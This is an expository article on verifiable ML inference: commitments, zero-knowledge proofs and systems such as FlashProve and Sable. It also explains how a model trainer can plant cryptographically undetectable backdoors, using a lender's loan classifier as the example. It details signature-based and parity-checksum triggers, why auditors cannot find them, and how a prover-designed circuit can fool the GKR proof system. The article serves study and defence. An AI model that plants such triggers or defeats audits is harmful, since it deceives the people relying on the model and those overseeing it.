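# Undetectable backdoors in committed models and the limits of proving individual inferences

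## Committed models, proofs about single outputs, and hidden triggers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's output by slightly altering the input. Since 2022, cryptographers have shown that a trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find, in certain cases even when the tester has every number in the model. Separate cryptographic methods let the owner of a secret model publish a kind of fingerprint of it and then prove that each individual output came from that model. Both lines of work matter to anyone who relies on a model they did not train and cannot inspect. The proofs guard against an owner who swaps models or makes up outputs, but not against a backdoor planted by whoever built the model.

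The running example is a lender that uses a software agent to decide on loan applications. The agent holds a model that takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and returns approval or refusal. Applicants also use software agents to apply. The lender doesn't want to publish the model, because rivals would copy it and applicants would game it. Instead, its agent publishes a commitment to the model and attaches a proof to every decision. But the lender hired an outside firm to train the model, and that firm may have planted a trigger.

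The case adapts an example from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in which a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier to a provider called Snoogle. The bank can check accuracy by running the classifier on labelled applications it held back and counting the errors, but these spot checks miss rare inputs. Snoogle can therefore deliver an accurate classifier and also sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells a customer which few bits of the application to change so that the bank always approves it. The change might be in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the customer asks for 20,013 dollars instead of 20,000. In the 2022 version the bank holds the classifier and tests it, whereas here the applicants' agents do the checking and never see the model.

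### The model in the locked box

A model, for these purposes, is a function: an application goes in and a decision comes out. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write it as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whoever fixes the architecture and the weights fixes the answer to every possible application, including the enormous number that nobody will ever submit. (A model that draws random numbers as it runs fits the same picture if the random numbers count as part of the input.)

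To commit to the weights, the lender's agent publishes a string computed from them. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, compares this to handing over a locked box. The sender can no longer change what is inside, which cryptographers call binding, and the receiver cannot look inside until the sender supplies the key, which they call hiding. A common method is to append a long random string to the weights and apply a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a fixed length, such as 256 bits. The commitment is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The random string is needed for hiding, because without it a rival who suspected the lender of using a particular public model could hash that model and compare the results.

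Binding matters to applicants because it stops the lender's agent from switching to a harsher model while claiming that nothing has changed. It does not restrict what the committed model contains. If the training firm planted a trigger before the lender made the commitment, the lender has committed to the trigger as well, quite possibly without knowing it.

### Proving a decision without opening the box

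A commitment to the model's weights doesn't by itself give an applicant anything to check. The lender's agent also has to show that a given decision came from the committed weights, without revealing them. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible, with the lender's agent as the prover and the applicant's agent as the verifier. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), while any cheating prover has at most a tiny probability of convincing the verifier of a false one (soundness). The verifier learns nothing beyond the fact that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

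For example, Goldreich describes a prover who claims to know how to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The prover wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the colouring. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random, puts each dot's colour in its own locked box and sends the boxes to the verifier. The verifier picks a line at random, the prover opens the boxes for the two dots it joins, and the verifier checks that their colours differ.

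If no proper colouring exists, at least one line must fail the check, and the verifier has some chance of picking it. With 100 lines, a cheating prover survives a single round with probability at most 0.99, and 2,000 rounds with probability at most about two in a billion. An honest prover reveals nothing about the colouring, because the verifier sees only a pair of different colours, freshly shuffled each round, and could have generated such pairs itself at random. The formal definition of zero knowledge generalises this idea by requiring that the verifier could have simulated whatever it gets out of the exchange without talking to the prover.

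Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proved a theorem that covers far more than the colouring puzzle. If one-way functions (explained below) exist, then every statement that a computer can check quickly when given the right hint has a zero-knowledge proof. One such statement is "The weights in this box turn this application into a refusal", where the hint is the weights themselves.

Unlike the colouring protocol, many working systems replace the back-and-forth with a single string that the prover sends. Peng and colleagues note that checking the string usually takes far less computation than producing it, so an applicant's agent can run on modest hardware. Soundness also tends to be a little weaker, because it holds against cheats with realistic computing power, but one with unlimited time might get through. Peng and colleagues also distinguish proofs about training, about a test score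 and about a single output. The lender's agent in the example supplies only proofs about single outputs.

### What "infeasible" means

Cryptographers have exact meanings for the words "practical", "quickly" and "realistic" used so far. Their definitions are easiest to introduce with the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two primes is the usual candidate. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product in a human lifetime. Garg (2026), in *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, gives the example of password hashing, where a website should be able to compute the hash of a password, but a thief who steals the hash should not be able to recover the password.

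One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures. A signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. She can use the signing key to sign any message, and anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Nobody else can forge a signature on a new message, even after persuading her to sign many others of their choosing. A backdoor can use this asymmetry. A program that contains only the verification key can recognise signed inputs and react to them, but someone who takes the program apart will not learn how to sign an input.

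"Hard" and "easy" here refer to how running time grows with the security parameter $n$, which sets key lengths. An efficient algorithm takes polynomial time, at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Exponential time, such as $2^n$, counts as infeasible. For $n = 128$, $n^3$ is about two million steps, while $2^n$ is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which would take a machine doing a trillion steps a second about $10^{19}$ years. The definitions are deliberately generous to the attacker. Goldreich explains that honest users' algorithms must run within a small, known polynomial time, while the attacker's may take any polynomial time and make random choices.

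An attacker might guess the key correctly, so security requires only that the chance of failure be negligible. A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it drops below one over every polynomial in $n$ and stays there. This threshold is used because a negligible chance stays negligible even if the attacker repeats the attempt a polynomial number of times. In Garg's examples, $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $n^{-3}$ is not. At $n = 128$, $n^{-3}$ is about one in two million, so an attacker with a few million tries should expect to succeed. By contrast, $2^{-n}$ is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, far below the roughly $10^{-12}$ chance Garg gives for lightning striking the same person twice in a lifetime.

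The idea that backdoors need most is indistinguishability. Take two sources of objects, $X_n$ and $Y_n$, and any efficient test $A$ that looks at one object and answers 1 or 0. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such test, the gap

$$\left|\Pr[A(X_n)=1]-\Pr[A(Y_n)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. In the loan case the first source is the honest training algorithm, meaning the procedure that the firm was supposed to run, and the second is the firm's doctored version of it. The test is the auditor, whoever that may be. An auditor who cries "backdoor" on 31% of the doctored models and on 31% of the honest ones has found out nothing, however clever the audit. There is a stronger notion too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a construction for which extra computing power would not rescue the auditor either.

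Every claim that rests on computational hardness is conditional, because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that no candidate now in use has been proved one-way. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, a famous open problem in computer science, and Goldreich thinks it would be significantly harder than that. He justifies assuming that they exist by citing "the combined beliefs of hundreds (or thousands) of researchers". Cryptographers prove reductions from this assumption. For example, they show how to use a program that forges signatures to build one that inverts the one-way function. A theorem that a backdoor is undetectable similarly shows how to turn a successful auditor into a solver for a problem that people have tried and failed to solve for decades.

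This should give the applicant little comfort. The weaker kind of undetectable backdoor, which defeats auditors who can only query the model, requires only that one-way functions exist. Commitments that are both hiding and binding require them too. If one-way functions don't exist, the trigger may become findable, but the commitment also breaks and the lender's proofs become unreliable. So if the applicant's agent can trust the commitment, a trainer can also hide a trigger from queries. The stronger backdoors, which survive inspection of the weights, need more specific assumptions, which are easier to doubt.

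### Planted triggers and ordinary weak spots

Machine-learning models have weak spots that nobody planted. A slight change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can make a model get it wrong. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. If a refused applicant finds that an odd change to the form produces an approval, that alone is not evidence that the firm that trained the model planted the weakness.

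A backdoor differs from a natural adversarial example in who can use it and how much the input must change. Anyone with enough patience may find a natural adversarial example, but turning an ordinary application into a triggered one requires the backdoor key, which the firm keeps and can charge others to use. For an input with $d$ coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues say natural adversarial examples need a change of around $\sqrt{d}$, because of how distances behave in many dimensions. Their planted triggers need about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$. With 10,000 coordinates, the first figure is 100, and the second is 10 if $\epsilon$ is a quarter.

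For auditing, the most important difference between backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples is that a backdoor does not need a pre-existing weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this matters even for an ideal training algorithm whose models have no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor relative to that algorithm, then there is a model in which every input has a triggered neighbour, and no efficient auditor can tell it from the robust one. Better training methods do not help a client who cannot tell whether the trainer used them faithfully. Even a proof that the firm ran the right procedure on the right data can fail to rule out a backdoor, because some of the constructions tamper only with the random numbers that training starts from.

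Some ways of planting a trigger are less powerful than this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. A training run that picks up the rule from these examples is an algorithm for learning it, so a defender with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The argument assumes the defender has labelled triggers without showing where they would come from, and it is about recovering the rule rather than detecting a backdoor. It also helps little in the loan case, because the training firm picks the random numbers and can write the weights directly, and the applicants' agents do not have the weights.

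Suppose an applicant's agent has collected ten thousand decisions, some from its own client and the rest shared by other applicants' agents, and has verified a proof for each. The model remains hidden, but the proofs show that each decision is what the committed model computes. Tomorrow a stranger will ask for 20,013 dollars. What does the agent know about that decision, or about any other it has not seen proved?

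## What a proof of inference establishes

Each proof that the applicant's agent has checked concerns one application and one decision. Write $c$ for the lender's published commitment, $x$ for the application and $y$ for the decision. The lender's agent proves that there exist weights $w$ and a random string $r$ such that

$$\mathrm{Com}(w; r) = c \quad \text{and} \quad f_w(x) = y.$$

$\mathrm{Com}$ is the public procedure for making commitments, and $f_w$ is the model with the weights $w$ filled in. The verifier knows $c$, $x$, $y$ and the general form of $f$, but only the prover knows $w$ and $r$. The same $w$ appears in both conditions, which ties the decision to the committed weights.

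The literal claim that suitable $w$ and $r$ exist is too weak. If the commitment is a 256-bit hash, a vast number of possible files share it, and some of them would almost certainly produce a refusal for any given application, so the claim would be true of nearly any decision the lender announced. Practical systems aim for a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must hold suitable $w$ and $r$, in the sense that a program with full access to the prover could extract them. Since the commitment is binding, the prover must be using the weights it committed to, and the same ones in all ten thousand proofs.

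Some models draw random numbers as they run, as language models do when they pick the next word. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, includes in the statement being proved a random seed that the server did not choose. Otherwise, the server could try seeds until one produced the answer its operator wanted.

### From a network to a list of equations

The proof systems work on whole numbers, while most models use floating-point arithmetic, a computer's approximate version of decimals. So the first step is to convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic. The lender's agent might multiply every number by 1,000 and round, so that a weight of 0.7312 becomes 731 and an input of 0.42 becomes 420. Their product is 307,020. Dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives 307, which represents 0.307, close to the true product of 0.3071.

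Next, a compiler turns the network into a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications in which each result has to satisfy an equation. Some steps in a network, such as rounding, are hard to express as sums and products. The prover handles these by showing that the input and output appear in the same row of a public table.

The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at twelve. In Sable the prime is 2,130,706,433, and Solberg notes that one routine sum inside a language model can reach about a quarter of it. If a sum exceeded the prime, a prover could claim a value that was wrong by exactly the prime, and every equation would still hold. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to each equation to prevent wrapping, and proves that each step of the circuit allows only one output.

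After the circuit is fixed, the lender's agent commits to the weights once. For each application, it runs the model, records every intermediate value, commits to that record, and proves that the recorded values satisfy all the equations.

Randomness lets the verifier catch one wrong number among billions without redoing the work. Suppose the prover claims that two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, multiply to give $C$. The verifier picks a random column of numbers $v$ and compares $A(Bv)$ with $Cv$, which takes far fewer steps than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two results agree with probability at most one over the prime. Real systems use more elaborate versions of this check, which cover every layer and don't require the verifier to hold the tables.

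With the Fiat–Shamir technique, the prover can avoid exchanging messages with the verifier by generating the verifier's random choices itself, from a hash of everything it has committed to so far. If the prover changes any of that material, the hash changes too, and the prover faces new random checks.

The applicant can get an answer before the proof is ready. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest a "predict, then prove" arrangement in which the provider returns the output immediately and sends the proof seconds or minutes later.

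### What the verifier learns about the model

A zero-knowledge system keeps a model's weights secret, but usually not its architecture. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs implicitly reveal the general design, such as whether the model is a transformer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve also hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

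Other systems, such as Sable, do not yet produce zero-knowledge proofs. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would leak a closed model's weights. The applicants' agents have collected half that number, so a lender with a secret model could not use Sable in its current form. Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public.

### What each proof rules out

A valid proof means that the lender's agent did not invent the refusal or run a different model for this applicant. Swapping models is a realistic worry because a smaller model costs less to run. Qu, Sun and colleagues give this as their reason for building *zkGPT*. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, mention a worse version called fairwashing, in which a provider shows the auditor an unbiased model and uses a biased one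 on the public. Fairwashing fails if the auditor and the public both check proofs against the same $c$.

The statement doesn't cover whether $y$ is a good decision. A model that refuses everyone over fifty still yields valid proofs. The statement also doesn't cover where $x$ comes from. If the application gives a false income, the proof shows only what the model computes from that false income. The lender may also add its own material to $x$, such as a credit score from an agency or, if the model is a language model, instructions placed before the application.

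If the lender keeps some extra input $h$ secret, the statement being proved becomes "there exist $w$, $r$ and $h$ such that the model returns $y$ on $x$ and $h$", and the prover can search for an $h$ that produces the decision it wants. The remedy is to commit to $h$ as well. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking commercial language-model services, includes hidden prompts in the commitment for the whole service, but explicitly does not cover whether the information outside tools return is true.

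Finally, each statement covers only one application. The agent has checked ten thousand statements, and none of them covers the stranger's request for 20,013 dollars. If an honest model and a backdoored one agree on those ten thousand applications, all of the statements are true for either model. Because the proofs are zero-knowledge, the agent can't learn anything else from them that would distinguish the two.

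### Bundling proofs into a test score

South and colleagues showed how to combine single proofs into a claim about a model's performance, which they call a verifiable evaluation. The provider runs the committed model on every example in a test set and proves each output. All the proofs carry the same hash of the weights. Anyone with the correct answers $t_i$ can then check a claimed accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_w(x_i)=t_i\right],$$

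where the bracket counts 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Later, a user who receives a decision can ask for a proof with the same hash and so confirm that the tested model made it.

They describe several ways to publish the result. The simplest is to publish all the proofs together, which lets outsiders calculate other measures, such as accuracy for each racial group in a face-recognition test. But it also exposes the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train a copy. Alternatively, the provider can make a further proof that it checked all the individual proofs and added up the score correctly, and publish only the score. This takes more computation, and someone has to audit the scoring code.

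The complete bundle for a small network that reads handwritten digits took less than 100 megabytes. MNIST, the usual test set for that task, has 10,000 images, so each proof took about 10 kilobytes at most. A bundle of the same size would hold the ten thousand loan decisions.

The evaluation covers a finite list of inputs, whatever form it takes. Suppose the lender accepts 100,000 different loan amounts, 1,000 income levels and 80 ages. That allows eight billion different applications, even before counting names and addresses, and ten thousand proofs cover about one in 800,000 of them. If someone draws the test applications at random, the score also supports a statistical estimate for similar applications, but it would be the same if one of the untested applications contained a trigger.

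South and colleagues make a similar distinction for users who challenge a provider to prove a past output. A successful proof guarantees "only this inference, not all previous inferences", though random challenges make systematic cheating risky.

### How large a model, and at what price

Until recently, these proofs were practical only for small models. Anchuri and colleagues write that such proofs usually add an overhead of at least a thousand times the original computation, and they cite a time of about 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with 13 billion parameters (weights). Solberg reports that zkGPT, published in 2025, proves an inference by GPT-2, a much smaller model, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

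Two systems published in November 2026 work on much larger models. FlashProve handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only part of its network, about 17 billion parameters, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sable's main test was on Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token. The figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for Sable from Solberg.

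| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Length of text in one proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Hardware | One H100 graphics processor and 24 processor cores | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second | 92.5 seconds, or about 44 tokens a second |
| Proof size | 18.78 megabytes | 134.8 mebibytes |
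| Checking time | About 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
| Proving time compared with normal running | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Each team measured its own system, and the overheads use different baselines, so the last comparison is rough. Both teams have released their code, so others can repeat the measurements. Attestable, a company that Infobae mentions, claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but has not published its code, so its claim deserves less weight. *NanoZK* (2026) reports proofs of under four kilobytes for each component of a language model, but it measures complete layers only up to a very small size, and its figure for a model like GPT-2 is a projection.

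The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. FlashProve can also check every token in a reply, but against a looser standard. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports no measurable loss of speed from checking them all. Sable covers the entire reply, including random sampling and the rule for when to stop. Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept a reply cut short as a valid shorter reply. This hardly matters for a one-word loan decision, but it matters a good deal for a letter that says "approved" and then lists conditions, since the conditions could be cut off.

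The June survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls such systems early-stage infrastructure and not a drop-in replacement for ordinary high-volume service. That still seems right for a chat service, where a fortyfold increase in computing would be ruinous. For the lender in the running example, though, cost is no longer a good reason to leave decisions unproved. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is little next to the other costs of making a loan, and a classifier that reads five fields is far smaller than any of these language models.

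FlashProve's method of hiding the weights uses a commitment that takes about 39 minutes to prepare and serves roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. A lender would then also have to prove that the new commitment is to the same weights, because it could otherwise swap models during the changeover.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the work by checking only a small sample of the computation. The server commits to the value of every neuron, or unit of the network, during the run. The client picks an output neuron at random and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, using the correct weights. It then picks one of those neurons at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. The researchers first tried checking isolated neurons, but the differences between two models appeared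 mainly in the late layers, so a random check often missed them. A path also has to end at the real input, which the server cannot alter.

Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the protocol doesn't guarantee exact correctness. It offers what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, meaning that the client can detect a server that used a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one. They tested the method on an image classifier and on the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7B. Several natural ways of forging the record failed, but the experiments don't rule out a cleverer forgery. The basic protocol is also not zero-knowledge, because the opened values reveal information about the model.

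This is a poor trade for anyone worried about backdoors. A backdoored copy of a model can agree with the original on almost every input, so it does not differ substantially in the sense the guarantee requires. The lender's agent cannot swap in such a copy after making the commitment if a full proof is required, but Anchuri and colleagues do not claim that the lighter check would detect the swap.

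FlashProve-Next also relies on samples, but keeps the weights secret. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, $k$ random samples detect it with probability $1-(1-\sigma)^k$. When half is bad, 20 samples miss it about once in a million attempts. When only one step in a million is bad, even 105 samples detect it only about once in 10,000 attempts. Song acknowledges this limitation. At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be tolerable for someone worried about being overcharged for a cheap model, but changing one word can turn an approval into a refusal.

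### The model tested and the model proved

Converting a model to whole numbers changes it slightly, and the proof applies to the converted version. Solberg compared Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual floating-point version on a standard collection of text. Their most likely next tokens differed at 13.7% of positions. Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions for FlashProve on two sets of text.

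Small disagreements add up over a long reply. If each token has a 93% chance of matching, independently of the others, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position, which is unsurprising given this estimate.

Song rejects whole-number substitutes altogether for this reason. A provider that serves the floating-point model will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer, and the failure can leak information about the hidden computation. Solberg solves this by serving the whole-number model, so users get exactly what the proof covers. The loss of quality seems modest on ordinary tests. On two related Qwen3 models, scores for general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the originals.

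Solberg's solution is better for the lender, provided that every test also uses the whole-number version. Two versions can both have good average scores and still disagree on a particular application, so a result for the floating-point model is little evidence of how the whole-number version handles a rare input on which they differ. An auditor who inspected the original before conversion would have to repeat the inspection on the model that the lender committed to.

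### When the prover chooses the circuit

The applicant's agent also has to trust the circuit. If the lender designs it alone and leaves out an equation, the lender may be able to choose a number freely and still produce a valid proof. If the circuit is public, others can check it for such mistakes. The software that checks proofs can also have faults. FlashProve's team proved their protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

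The Fiat–Shamir technique can cause a more surprising failure. Security arguments for it, including Solberg's, usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. But a real hash function is a short public program that a circuit can contain. A prover who designs the circuit can therefore make it calculate the supposedly unpredictable checks in advance and adjust itself to pass them. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that a prover can use this method to get a false statement accepted by GKR, a standard proof system. Peng and colleagues note that many proof systems for neural networks build on GKR or a close relative.

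The attack needs a specially built circuit, so it does not show that proofs about ordinary networks are unsound. But it gives applicants a reason to refuse a circuit the lender designed. They can insist on a standard architecture and a public compiler, and have someone else generate the circuit before the lender makes its commitment, so that the lender chooses only the weights.

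## A backdoor that no query can find

Even if the applicants insist on a standard architecture and a public compiler, the lender still supplies the weights, which may contain a hidden trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a trigger to any classifier so that no efficient auditor can find it just by submitting inputs and reading outputs. The method is short, but defining "find" precisely takes more care.

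### Two algorithms and a key

Their definition compares two ways of producing a model. The honest training algorithm, Train, draws labelled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier $h$. A dishonest firm instead runs an algorithm called Backdoor on the same data. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$, which the firm delivers, and a backdoor key, which the firm keeps. A companion algorithm, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the backdoor key and returns a triggered input $x'$ such that

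$$\|x-x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The classifier outputs 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The distance $\|x-x'\|$ between the two inputs could be, for example, the number of entries that differ, and $\gamma$ is the largest distance allowed. Without this limit, Activate could meet the definition trivially by replacing a refused application with somebody else's approved one. For a model that outputs a score between −1 and 1, Activate also receives a target of 1 or −1 and must bring the score within a stated margin of it.

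The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces, whatever the data. For black-box undetectability, the auditor can only submit inputs of its choice and read the outputs. For white-box undetectability, the auditor must fail even with the complete description of the model, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a white-box auditor can run every check that a black-box auditor can. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version in which the auditor learns only averages, such as the error rate. Someone who reads only the lender's published test score is in that position.

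An auditor with query access can measure accuracy, so a model with a black-box undetectable backdoor must be almost exactly as accurate as one produced by Train. Triggered inputs must therefore be extremely rare among real applications.

### Undetectable relative to which algorithm?

All of these definitions name a particular honest algorithm, and that choice can determine whether a backdoor is detectable. Suppose that Train ignored its data and always returned the same file, a model that approves everybody. An auditor with the weights would catch any backdoor by comparing files, but an auditor limited to queries still couldn't detect one made with the construction described below, which works on that model as well as on any other. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Black-box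 undetectable backdoors exist for arbitrary training procedures, but they think white-box ones probably don't, so a white-box result has to restrict the kind of training.

The honest algorithm might also produce models that already contain a trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) proposes adding a signature check to a model as a watermark. The owner signs some chosen images, and a copy of the model gives prearranged wrong labels for them when it receives the valid signatures, which helps to show where the copy came from. If a vendor's normal product includes such a check, a model with a backdoor of the same form is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights, but only because the normal product has the same kind of trigger. A lender that wants a meaningful audit should therefore write the training procedure into the contract, and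 be wary of any procedure that allows such a check.

### A warm-up with parities

The crudest backdoor uses a password. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a model that checks the least significant bits of the input for a fixed string. If the string is there, the model returns the output that the neighbouring bits specify. Otherwise it behaves normally. But anyone with the code can read the password, and anyone who learns it can trigger the backdoor on any input.

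Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a checksum, which spreads the password over the whole input. Suppose that an application consists of 12 numbers, each measured from the average applicant, so that a positive number means above average. The training firm divides them into four groups of three and tosses a coin to pick a secret bit for each group. To check an application, the model counts the numbers in each group that are zero or more. An odd count gives a parity of 1, and an even count gives 0. The application passes if all four parities match the secret bits. In symbols, with $n$ groups $I_1,\dots,I_n$ and secret bits $v_1,\dots,v_n$, it passes if

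$$\bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)=v_i \quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for a number that is zero or more and 0 for a negative one, and $\oplus$ adds bits and keeps only whether the total is odd.

| Group | Original numbers | Parity | Secret bit | Triggered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −1.2, 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8, −1.2, −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5, −0.1, 2.0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5, −0.1, 2.0 |
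| 3 | 1.1, 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.1, −0.4, 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.9, −0.7, −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.9, 0.7, 0.2 |

Each parity has a 1/2 chance of matching its coin toss, so any fixed application passes with probability 1/16. This one fails because groups 1 and 3 don't match. Someone who knows the secret bits can make a group match by flipping the sign of one number in it, preferably one close to zero so that the change is small. No application needs more than four flips to pass.

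When an application passes the check, the model returns the sign of one designated number, here the last, instead of its normal result. That number is −0.2, which would mean refusal, so the firm's customer changes it to 0.2. This changes the parity of group 4, so the customer also flips the sign of −0.7 to restore it. The triggered version in the table needs four flips in total, and no application would need more than five.

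With four groups, an auditor who tried applications at random would hit the trigger about once in 16 attempts. With 256 groups, a fixed application passes with probability $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$, and a million queries raise the chance of success to at most about $10^{-71}$. Each failed query eliminates only one combination of secret bits, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

The checksum still has both of the password's faults. An inspector who looks at the network can find the part that computes the parities. The secret also leaks through use, because anyone who knows the groups can work out the parities of one triggered application and read off all the secret bits. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even if the firm keeps the groups secret too, a large enough collection of triggered inputs would reveal how to make more.

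### Replacing the secret bits with a signature

A digital signature stops this leak, because the model then contains only the verification key. Goldwasser and colleagues split the input into three parts, $(w, y, \sigma)$. Most of the application is in $w$. The single bit $y$ holds the requested decision, 0 for approval and 1 for refusal, and $\sigma$ is a stretch of $n$ bits with room for a signature. The backdoored model computes

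$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In an ordinary application, the bits in the positions of $y$ and $\sigma$ do not form a valid signature, so $h$ makes the decision as usual. The backdoor key is the signing key. To trigger an approval, Activate sets $y$ to 0, signs $(w, 0)$, and writes the signature over $\sigma$. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input.

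The firm can wrap this check around any model it already has, without access to the training data. Someone who didn't train the model could therefore add the check too, such as a contractor who converts the finished model to whole numbers for the proof system, provided the lender has not yet made its commitment.

The last two digits of a loan amount are too short to hold a signature. They hold fewer than seven bits, while a signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes 512. An auditor could also find such a short trigger by trying all 100 endings. The request for 20,013 dollars therefore stands in for a richer application, perhaps one that includes a scan of an identity card. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, and changing the lowest bit of 513 of them makes no visible difference.

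Ngo and colleagues built a backdoor of this kind for images. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixels and ran a signature checker alongside ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The message includes the image's correct label. When the signature is valid, the program moves the top score to a different label.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the clean classifier was right on 92.26% of the original images and 92.29% of the images with hidden bits. The backdoored system also scored 92.29% when the signature was in the wrong place, but its accuracy fell to 0.80% when the signature was in the right place. On ImageNet, a larger collection with many more categories, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. The results confirm that the construction is easy to build and leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. The checker was separate software, so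 the results don't show whether a check can be hidden inside a network's weights.

### Why finding the trigger means forging a signature

The proof of black-box undetectability turns a successful auditor into a forger. The models $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature. Unless the auditor submits a valid signature at some point, its whole session runs identically with either model and it reaches the same verdict. If $A^{h}$ stands for the verdict of an auditor $A$ that queries $h$, with 1 meaning "backdoor", then

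$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right| \le \Pr[A \text{ submits a valid signature}].$$

A forger who has only a signer's verification key can train an honest model $h$, let the auditor query it, and run the signature check on every query. If a query passes, the forger has a valid signature that the signer never made. The forger's probability of success is therefore exactly the probability that the auditor submits a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, this probability is negligible, and so is the gap between the auditor's verdicts. The argument does not depend on what the auditor does between queries, so it also covers testing methods not yet invented.

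This undetectability depends on the auditor seeing only outputs, but an auditor may also be able to time a real system's responses. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, extracting the long signatures of Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, took up to 25.8 times as long as classification. Their program looks for a signature in every image, so the delay would also affect ordinary queries, and an auditor who knew how fast the honest model should run might notice. Ngo and colleagues expect parallel processing to reduce the delay, and it would be less noticeable in a larger model.

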